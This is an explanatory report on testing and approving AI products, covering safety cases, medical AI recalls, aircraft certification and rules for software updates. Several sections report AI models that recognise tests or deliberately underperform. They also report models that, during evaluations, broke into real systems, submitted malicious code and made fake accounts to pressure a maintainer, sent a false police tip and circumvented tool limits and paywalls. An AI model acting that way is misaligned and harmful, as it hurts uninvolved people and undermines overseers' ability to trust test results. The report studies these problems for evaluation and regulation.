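Test results may be much weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no serious misbehaviour. If all 1,000 count, the rule of 3/n puts the rate below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, a cautious tester might count only the other 40, which rule out only rates above about 7%. Even that may be too optimistic, because the scenarios that raised no suspicion were perhaps the ones that least tempted the model to misbehave.

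Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product that behaved differently when tested. For years, American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised these conditions from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls properly only then. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted measuring equipment to cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and found that one model gave off 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The company admitted the deception in September 2015. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

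Volkswagen's cars had passed a demanding test with a sound pass mark, and more laboratory runs would only have confirmed the wrong answer. The same applies to a model that recognises its tests. The comparison is otherwise imperfect, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test-detecting switch on purpose and investigators could look for it in the code. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no single piece of code to find. A model that believes it is being tested may also behave worse instead of better, for example if it mistakes real people for part of a simulation.

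The closest equivalent to a road test is a scenario rebuilt from real tasks that the developer's staff have given a model, with the original files and their clutter. Testers can then check whether the model can tell the rebuilt scenario from the original. Souly and colleagues found that two of the models they tested could distinguish tests from real use when asked, though the models did not always mention it unprompted.

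Testers can also find the pattern of internal activity that occurs when a model recognises a test, suppress it and run the same scenarios again. If misbehaviour rises from 1 case in 1,000 to 30, the first result was low largely because the model recognised the test. If the rate stays the same, that is some reassurance, though the suppression may have been incomplete or may have disturbed something else. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models, warns that without such access governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

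### When the test does the harm

Unlike a test of the X-ray program on stored images, a cyber test of a general-purpose model can hurt people, because the model may use real tools. In 2026, several of these tests affected people who were not involved in them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Each time, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, seven months after it happened, while gathering records for the outside evaluator METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious.

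The British institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access because a real attacker would have the same tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Although UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted, nobody had asked the maintainer to take part in the experiment.

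These events are also relevant to test recognition because of how the model reasoned. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a closed simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because otherwise nearly any failure could be excused by saying the model thought it was in a test.

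Harm can also come from tests that have nothing to do with hacking. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude:

- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its own browsing tool

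Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police marked the tip as spam and criticised the two-month delay before they heard about the incident.

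UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of its work at the end of September: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs tests. Other testers could add a simple check for the configuration error in the earlier cases. Before each run, they would try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and go ahead only if the attempt failed.

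A model tested without a live internet connection may score lower than a real attacker's copy would. Testers can supply a stored copy of part of the internet, but pages that never change and forms that don't work can reveal that it is a test. Testers may have to run a realistic test on ordinary tasks and a closed one on dangerous tasks, and accept that neither will give a complete answer.

### Should testing be compulsory?

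Under a voluntary system, the developer decides who examines its model, how much they see and sometimes what they may publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR on such terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. But a developer with worse results would have more reason to use a veto, and might not invite a review at all if the results were bad enough.

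Voluntary testing has advantages because developers know their models best and testers can change a method within weeks if no regulation prescribes it. A compulsory test also needs a pass mark that reliably indicates safety. If a model recognises nearly every test, an official approval could give customers more confidence than the evidence supports, and the developer could cite it after an accident.

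The American scheme is also less voluntary than it looks. Forlini reports that in June the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they returned. The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks the new framework could become a standard that companies feel obliged to meet. Developers would then be under pressure to comply, as they would with a licence, but without the published criteria or right of appeal that normally come with one.

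Much of the disagreement comes from treating a requirement to test models and a requirement that they pass as one proposal. A law could require developers to give qualified testers deep access and let them publish their findings, and it could cover open models, without assuming that anyone can yet certify a model as safe. Such a law would also have settled the September dispute more securely than a change of mind in Washington, at least for models that a developer wanted to release in Britain.

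The power to block a release is easier to justify than a requirement for approval, because tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, it has that ability, whether or not it recognized the test. If it fails to break in, or behaves well, it may have had weak tools or too little time, or it may have recognized the test. A regulator could therefore block a release on a bad result with some confidence, but would need other evidence to support a good result, which the next section discusses.

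Even a strict rule about release would come too late for some of these risks. The fourth incident that Anthropic found involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in January 2026, before the model was on sale. Developers also use new models for their own work before customers can buy them. To cover these risks, a rule would have to apply as soon as a developer connects a model to real systems, even for a test.

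## Deciding whether the evidence justifies release

Testing cannot make a company certain that its product is safe, so someone has to decide whether to release it while some doubt remains. How much doubt is acceptable depends on what people could gain from a safe product and lose from an unsafe one.

### A rule for the decision

Suppose that releasing a safe product brings a benefit B, releasing an unsafe one causes a loss L, and keeping either off the market brings nothing. If p is the probability that the product is unsafe, release brings (1 − p)B − pL on average. That is more than nothing when:

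p < B / (B + L)

If L is 50 times B, the limit is 1/51, or about 2%. If L is only 10 times B, it is about 9%.

For the X-ray program, B is the value of earlier treatment for patients with collapsed lungs. L is the harm a bad version does before someone notices and switches it off, so L is smaller at a hospital that would notice within a week than at one that would take two years. "Unsafe" also needs a definite meaning, such as missing one of the four pass marks in real use.

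A test changes p. If 100 of 1,000 products like this one are unsafe, and the test catches 80% of the unsafe products and passes 95% of the safe ones, then 20 unsafe and 855 safe products pass. A product that passes therefore has a 20 in 875, or 2.3%, chance of being unsafe, which is still slightly above the limit. A second, independent test of the same quality passes 4 of those 20 unsafe products and 812 of the safe ones, which lowers the chance to 0.5%.

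| Chance of being unsafe before testing | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 8.3% | 1.9% |

Two tests are independent if an unsafe product that passes one is no more likely than other unsafe products to pass the other. Tests that both use X-rays from the same hospital would seldom meet this condition. If the second test caught only a tenth of the unsafe products that had passed the first, the chance that a product passing both was unsafe would be 2.2%, compared with 2.3% after the first test alone.

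The starting probability is the hardest number to justify. It should come from the record of similar products, and the assessor should choose it before seeing the results. Trying a range of values also helps, because people who disagree about the starting probability may still agree on the decision. In the table, for example, two passes are enough at any starting probability up to 30%.

The decision also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the company receives the whole benefit but would pay for only a tenth of the harm, because many injured patients never learn what delayed their treatment. Its own loss is then 5 times B, and its limit is one in six, or about 17%. If it considered only its own interests, it would skip testing and release a product that had a 10% chance of being unsafe.

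### Safety cases

Evidence about a product can come from different sources, such as a held-out test, a simulation and a trial in six hospitals. A *safety case* connects this evidence in one argument about the product's safety for a particular use in a particular setting. The new UN rules on automated driving also rely on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The method has since spread to other fields, including cars and healthcare.

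The developer first lists the hazards, then removes those it can and makes harm from the rest less likely or less severe. Some risk usually remains, and a named *risk owner* has to accept it or pay for more precautions. British regulators expect the owner to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner may stop when the cost of a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

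The argument then breaks the overall claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Part of the X-ray program's safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The program catches most untreated collapsed lungs | Held-out test at 28 hospitals | The radiologists who labelled the images missed the same difficult cases |
| Patients it misses do not wait dangerously long | Simulated queue and staged trial | The simulator assumes that radiologists never slow down |
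| Radiologists still read unflagged images carefully | Trial on random days | Staff take more care while researchers are watching |
| The hospital will notice if the program gets worse | Monitoring plan and drills | Nobody rechecks a sample of unflagged images |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists other kinds of evidence a safety case can use, including comparisons with human performance, expert judgement and explanations of how a model works internally.

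The doubts in the last column are called *defeaters*. Developers tend to overlook the weak points in their own argument, so Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend bringing in outsiders whose only task is to find them. They also calculated that, in a fragment of a safety case with seven parts that all had to hold, 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each part. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion would be about 70%.

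A product can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so a 30% chance that the argument fails is not a 30% chance that the product is unsafe. Suppose the product is certainly safe if the argument holds, and has its original 10% chance of being unsafe if the argument fails. The overall chance that it is unsafe is then 30% of 10%, or 3%. Raising confidence in each part of the argument to 97% lowers the overall chance to 1.9%, just inside the limit. Making two separate arguments for the weakest claim may achieve this with less effort than further work on one.

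"Safe enough" also needs a definition. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), both the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving and an earlier UN regulation define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline. The review finds it unclear how a manufacturer should deal with anything beyond overall accident statistics. A car that halved total deaths but killed more cyclists might meet the baseline, even though cyclists could fairly call their added risk unreasonable.

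Safety cases can become paperwork that justifies a decision the company has already made, a failure known as "paper safety". An assessor can ask which hazards led the developers to change the product. If none did, either the first design was unusually good or the developers wrote the case after finishing the product.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Feakins and colleagues think that work on the most advanced AI models risks producing safety that exists only on paper, because most of it justifies release by testing a finished model and finding nothing wrong. To show that an aircraft is safe, engineers point to decisions made throughout its design as well as to tests in which it did not crash. For an AI model, comparable evidence might include removing material about weapons from the training data.

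Barrett and colleagues describe several arguments a developer can make. In an *inability* argument, the developer claims that the model cannot cause a given harm. In a *control* argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm but claims that safeguards would prevent it. In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but can be relied on not to.

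Test recognition, described in the previous section, weakens the trustworthiness argument most. It also weakens an inability argument, because the model might deliberately do badly on tests. A control argument depends less on the model's good behaviour, because testers can instruct a model to evade the monitoring and measure how often it gets caught. The result is reliable only if the model tries its best to evade the monitoring and the safeguards are the ones that will operate after release.

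None of these arguments can easily support release when the possible loss is enormous. If L is a million times B, the limit is about one in a million, far lower than the tests in the previous section can establish. Feakins and colleagues propose the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" because multiplying even a tiny probability by an almost unlimited loss seems to rule out every release. But a developer can use this principle only to decide when to stop adding precautions. The remaining risk could still be too high, and a developer that accepts it does so on behalf of everyone else.

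### Recalls of medical AI with little public evidence

Regulators in the United States have accepted thin evidence for medical AI. Most products went through the 510(k) route, which usually requires no new clinical trial. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices, and only three devices had trials that measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search would have missed unregistered studies and those that the FDA's summaries did not link to.

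*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found safety assessment results in the summaries for only 28% of 691 devices. The share was 37% for devices authorised before 2021 and 13% for later ones. The FDA may have seen evidence that the summaries leave out, so a missing result does not prove that the company did no testing.

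Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. In a recall, the manufacturer corrects a product already on sale or removes it from the market, usually voluntarily. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Of the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, which suggests that more testing before sale might have found some of the faults.

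*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in raw recall rates across 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, including 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one.

Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences. For one typical kind of device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. They also compared devices that had a study with devices for which public information did not show whether a study existed. The adjusted *hazard ratio*, which is the rate of recalls over time in the second group divided by the rate in the first, was 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52. Because the interval includes 1, the result is compatible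 with no difference, but also with a large one. The researchers still treat missing information as a risk factor, because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. That standard is loose, and they overstate the result when they describe missing information as one of the most significant factors.

### Why the recall figures are hard to interpret

The main reason for caution is *confounding*, in which a third factor affects both the evidence and the recalls. Many AI devices are physical machines, such as scanners with built-in AI software. In the data from Ren and colleagues, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. The reasons for recall that Lin and colleagues list include a probe handle that could crack and a lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, neither of which a test of the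 algorithm would have found.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose clinical studies make no difference to recalls, and 12% of combined devices and 2% of standalone software products are recalled. If combined devices make up half of the products without a study but only a tenth of those with one, the recall rates will be 7% without a study and 3% with one. The difference in hardware alone would then produce a gap close to the one in the raw figures.

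Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty, year of clearance and type of company, but not for hardware. That omission could also explain part of their finding that devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but many large scanner manufacturers are publicly traded too.

A recall is also an imperfect sign of danger, because somebody has to notice the fault first. A careful company with many customers may therefore recall more products than a careless one with few. The two studies don't independently confirm each other either, because both drew their devices from the same FDA list.

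Some recalled products had problems that a laboratory test would probably miss. Ren and colleagues found reports of problems with use for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, more than for any other kind of problem. This category covers cases where people used the software in ways the manufacturer did not expect, or where the software behaved unexpectedly in use. The reports do not prove that use caused the recalls, although Ren and colleagues write in their summary that it most often triggered them.

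In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) attribute 68 of 162 recalls to software design and only two to user error. This seems to contradict Ren and colleagues' findings, but Chen and Teng's team counted the root causes given in recall records, which come mainly from manufacturers, while Ren's team counted problems in incident reports and safety notices. The same event can appear in both. If a radiologist takes an unflagged X-ray to be normal, the hospital may report a problem with use, and the manufacturer may later conclude that the screen was badly designed. A test on stored images would catch neither problem, which is a good reason to require a trial with real users.

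The recall studies support treating missing validation as a warning sign, but they do not show that validation prevents recalls. The argument for testing does not depend on these studies, because without a test the estimated chance that a product is unsafe stays at its initial value, which for many products is above the limit.

### Who judges the evidence

The decision rule and the safety case both assume that the assessor sees all the evidence and has no reason to misjudge it. Neither was true when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX.

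The FAA lets some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check on its behalf whether a design meets the rules. The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff published in 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew of the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said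 they perceived "undue pressure".

Most troubling, the rules allowed much of this. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result. Providers of AI products should have to share the results of every test that bears on safety, including tests they stopped early or considered flawed.

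Moving every decision to a government office would not be enough. According to the House Transportation Committee, FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. Outsiders also know less about a product than the people who built it. The provider's engineers could reasonably run most of the tests, while an outside body chooses the final test, receives the raw results and decides whether to allow release. Engineers should be able to take doubts straight to that body.

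A regulator can also test whether it is safe to delegate checks to a manufacturer. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that Boeing and government inspectors took weekly turns from September 2025 to make the final checks on new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the FAA gave the task back to Boeing. These checks cover individual aircraft, not the design, so they would not have revealed the fault in MCAS. Boeing's staff also presumably knew which weeks were theirs, so surprise inspections of aircraft that Boeing had already passed would be a harder test.

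Outside assessors also have a conflict of interest if the company they assess chooses and pays them, as providers usually do with notified bodies in the EU. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment on this problem in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired their own environmental auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

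The experiment covered 473 plants, according to 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other agencies recheck some of their reports. In the second year, these auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy. They reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the main result does not show which change mattered most.

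The EU could adopt most of this for notified bodies. An authority would assign the body, and a second body would repeat a sample of its tests. Repeating a test of the X-ray program is about as simple as measuring smoke from a chimney. A safety case is harder to recheck because two honest assessors may disagree about how serious a doubt is.

### Conditional and time-limited approval

An authority that is unsure about a product can allow limited use while the provider collects more evidence. A conditional approval might restrict the product to certain hospitals or require a radiologist to read every image within a set time. A time-limited approval expires unless the provider supplies the missing evidence. Lee and colleagues propose this for AI devices in the United States.

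Expiry is better than a power to withdraw approval, because it puts the burden of proof on the provider. To withdraw a product, a regulator must prove that something is wrong with it, often against the wishes of hospitals that have come to depend on it. Drug regulators have long experience with such schemes. In the EU, a conditional authorisation for a medicine lasts one year and can be renewed. In the United States, companies were often late with the studies they had promised in return for accelerated approval, and in 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a study be under way before it approves the drug.

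Abulibdeh and colleagues propose testing medical AI in three stages. A company would test its device on varied past data before clearance, then study its use in ordinary clinical work with at least 500 people around the time of clearance. After that, it would run a trial of at least 2,000 people at several centres, measuring patient outcomes. The order is sensible, but these sample sizes do not suit every product. If one X-ray in 100 shows an untreated collapsed lung, 500 patients would include about five such cases and 2,000 would include about 20. The requirement should set a minimum number of urgent cases instead of a minimum number of patients.

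Limited release can provide evidence that no affordable trial could. The staged trial described earlier could at best show that no more than about one in ten missed patients wait an hour longer than they would in arrival order. Suppose an authority then allowed 30 hospitals of the same size to use the program for a year. They would see about 10,950 urgent cases, and at a sensitivity of 90% the program would miss about 1,095. If none of those patients waited that extra hour, the upper limit would fall from about one in ten to about one in 365.

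A simplified calculation shows when limited release is worthwhile. Suppose a product has a 5% chance of being unsafe and would stay in use for ten years. It would bring one unit of benefit a year if safe and cause 50 units of harm a year if unsafe, and nobody would discover the fault without a special study.

| Choice | Average result over ten years |
|---|---|
| Never release | 0 |
| Release everywhere at once | −15.5 |
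| Release to a tenth of hospitals for a year, study the results, then decide | +5.7 |
| Spend the year on a study that harms nobody, then decide | +5.9 |

The table assumes that either study would catch 90% of unsafe products and wrongly stop 5% of safe ones. Limited release is far better than full release, but a study before sale is slightly better than limited release if it gives the same information. Conditional approval is therefore most useful when the missing information can come only from wider use, and a provider should not be able to use it to postpone tests it could have done in a laboratory.

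It also works only if the authority can end the release. A hospital can switch off the X-ray program, but nobody can recall an open general-purpose model after people have downloaded it.

### The cost of delay

Delay can also hurt people. If Waymo's estimate is right, its driverless cars have had about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. Keeping the cars off the road until their safety was beyond doubt would have given up that benefit. But neither the company nor the authorities could have known this when the cars first carried passengers. A regulator that relied on every developer's promise of similar benefits would also approve some dangerous products.

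The rule at the start of this section only compares releasing now with never releasing, so another test may be worthwhile even when a product satisfies it. Suppose a product had a 5% chance of being unsafe before testing and a 1.1% chance after passing one test. If the loss from releasing an unsafe product is 50 times the benefit B of releasing a safe one, releasing now is worth 0.44 B on average. Waiting for a second independent test raises this to 0.83 B, before accounting for the delay.

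If the second test takes up one of a product's ten useful years, the delay removes a tenth of that value and leaves 0.75 B, so waiting is clearly better. If the product would be useful for only two years, the delay removes half and leaves 0.41 B, so releasing it now is slightly better. Providers soon replace many AI products with new versions. For these products, a provider should run independent tests at the same time instead of one after another, and a regulator should specify early what evidence it will accept.

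## Testing products that change after approval

A test result applies to one version of an AI product, but providers keep releasing new versions as they retrain on new data, fix faults and add support for new equipment. A regulator can authorise only a version that will not change, require a new test and review for every change, or approve a range of changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass.

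Freezing the product is the simplest choice, but it stops the product from improving. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a diagnostic program whose developer retrained it as patient data accumulated. The frozen original kept a sensitivity of 57%, while the retrained versions reached about 95%. The original had learned from only about 20 patients, so most real products would gain far less from retraining. A frozen program can also get worse, for example when a hospital replaces its X-ray machines.

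Retesting every change keeps the evidence current but takes time. Six hospitals that each see one untreated collapsed lung a day would need about 60 days to collect the 363 urgent cases for the simplest test of the X-ray program, and the regulator's review would take longer still. A company on that schedule could not issue monthly updates. It might save up changes for one large release, which would delay repairs and make any new fault harder to trace.

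Approving changes in advance avoids much of this delay, but only when the provider can describe a change and design a test for it before making it.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the United States, a provider can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application for a medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the provider can later make the changes it lists without a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the FDA's final guidance for AI devices, applies to 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval submissions and divides a plan into three parts.

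The first part describes the modifications, which must be specific, limited and verifiable (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A provider might plan to reduce false alarms, accept images from another type of machine, or improve results for a defined group of patients. "Improve the algorithm" would be too vague, because nobody could write a test for it. The provider also states how often updates may come, whether they install automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same version.

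The second part is the modification protocol, which explains how the provider will develop, test and release each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data:** where the training and test data come from, and how the provider keeps the test data away from developers
- **Retraining:** what prompts it, and which parts of the model may change
- **Performance:** the study design, measures and pass marks, including checks that nothing else has got worse
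- **Release:** how users learn of the update, how the provider monitors it, and what would make the provider restore the old version

The protocol must also specify what happens when an update fails. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), a commentary on the December 2024 version of the guidance, explains that the provider must record an "unresolvable" failure and abandon the change. The provider may retest if it can resolve the failure, or if the cause is unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable when, for example, a test computer has crashed. But a company that found an excuse for every failure could keep retesting indefinitely, so the protocol should define which excuses are acceptable.

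The third part, the impact assessment, compares the device with and without each change, and sets out the benefits, the risks (including bias) and how the planned tests address those risks. It also covers the combined effect of the changes. If the X-ray program has a false-alarm rate of 8% and each of two planned changes adds 1.5 percentage points, either change alone would meet the 10% limit, but the two together would raise the rate to 11%.

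### Changes outside the plan

A provider can use the plan only for a listed change that it carries out exactly as the protocol prescribes. Any other change falls under the FDA's ordinary rules on modifications, and Brown and Szewczyk expect most such changes to need a new application. Most changes to the plan itself also need a new application. A provider that departs from its plan without permission risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

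The device must also keep its intended use. In the FDA's examples, a plan could cover retraining a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but not adding a new kind of prediction. A tool that examines skin lesions could be extended to more smartphones with good enough cameras, but not to heat-sensitive imaging or to use by patients themselves. The FDA Group, a consultancy, says that plans for medical devices in general are also unsuitable for safety repairs, new patient populations and most changes that may need new clinical data. A provider can hardly design the test for a safety repair before it knows what the fault is.

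The FDA also limits how planned changes affect later products. If a company uses another firm's device as its predicate, it must compare its product with that device as it was before any changes made under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it. This prevents updates that the agency never reviewed individually from becoming the standard for the next product.

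Few devices had a plan before the current guidance came out. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a product that helps to diagnose a form of lung scarring. The new version had to meet the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears), and no patient could appear in both the training and test data. For subgroups, the company compared the update with the previous version. That is sensible for one update, but if a company compares each update only with the version just before it, accuracy for a subgroup can fall a little each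 time.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*, even if the same customer continues to use it (Article 43(4)). Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The provider need not repeat the whole assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that the European Commission's general guide to product law requires no new tests for aspects that the change does not affect.

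Article 43(4) exempts systems that continue to learn after sale if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which DATUREX reproduces, describes these as systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. The X-ray program does not learn between releases, so the exemption does not fit it well. But its company can probably rely on Article 3(23) instead, because retraining planned for in the first assessment is not a substantial modification.

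This gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. A notified body can reject a plan for "periodic improvements in accuracy" and ask for pass marks. But a provider of recruitment software carries out its own assessment, so nobody else is there to object to a vague plan.

CERRE uses recruitment software to show how hard it is to tell whether a change is a substantial modification. In its example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, that is very likely a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. It is less clear if the retailer only extends the system to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings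 screen.

The two settings in the Hamburg simulation showed that changing the cut-off can matter a great deal. A provider should therefore test the whole range of cut-offs that customers can select, and lock any outside it.

In June 2026 the AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends that the guidelines include lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those in the EU's guidance on medical software. Such lists would help most with routine retraining, which nearly every provider does.

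### Software updates in vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates for vehicles, and the EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. An approval authority first checks the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer works out whether the update affects anything the vehicle's type-approval covers. If it doesn't, the manufacturer records its reasons and releases the update. If it does, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one.

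For updates sent over the air, the manufacturer must also show that a failed installation will leave the car with its old software or in a safe state. For changes that affect the approval, these rules are stricter than an FDA plan because the authority considers each change when it arises. They are more lenient in that the manufacturer decides which changes affect the approval.

Carmakers in the United States don't need federal approval to sell a car or to update its software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them an update meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Four months later, after crashes involving updated cars, the federal regulator opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate.

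### Small losses that add up

The rule for comparing versions matters as much as who applies it. If each update may be 2 points less sensitive than the last, five updates can lose 10 points in all, as can happen with successive products. Drug researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before.

Requiring an improvement somewhere does not prevent it. In one of the simulations by Feng and colleagues, each update was 2.5 points worse than the current version on either sensitivity or specificity, and 1.25 points better on the other. The developer alternated between the two, so two updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The researchers allowed a loss of up to 5 points on either measure,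 and the final sensitivity depended on the rule:

| Rule for accepting an update | Updates get steadily worse | Updates improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing updates with the original prevents a long decline, but it lets a company throw away later gains. If the X-ray program improved from 90% to 95%, an update at 89% could still pass. Comparing updates with every approved version did well in both simulations. A company can do this cheaply if it keeps the old versions and runs them all on the same new images.

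Stricter rules also delay good updates. In the simulation where retraining steadily helped, accepting every update without a test gave an average sensitivity of 92.2% over the whole period. Comparing each update with every approved version gave 82.5%, because good updates had to wait for proof. A regulator cannot know in advance which developers are bad, so some delay is reasonable to protect against them.

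None of these rules is reliable if conditions keep changing. When Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which inferior updates looked better at certain times, the strictest rule ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the earlier safeguards limit errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. A company should therefore check whether its patients and machines have changed before it relies on an earlier comparison.

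### Repeated tests and reused test sets

A company can wrongly approve an update even if it tests each one on fresh images against a fixed pass mark. If every update has a true sensitivity of exactly 85%, testing them is like taking the same test repeatedly. The chance that at least one passes by luck is again 12% for five updates, and it reaches 60% with monthly updates for three years.

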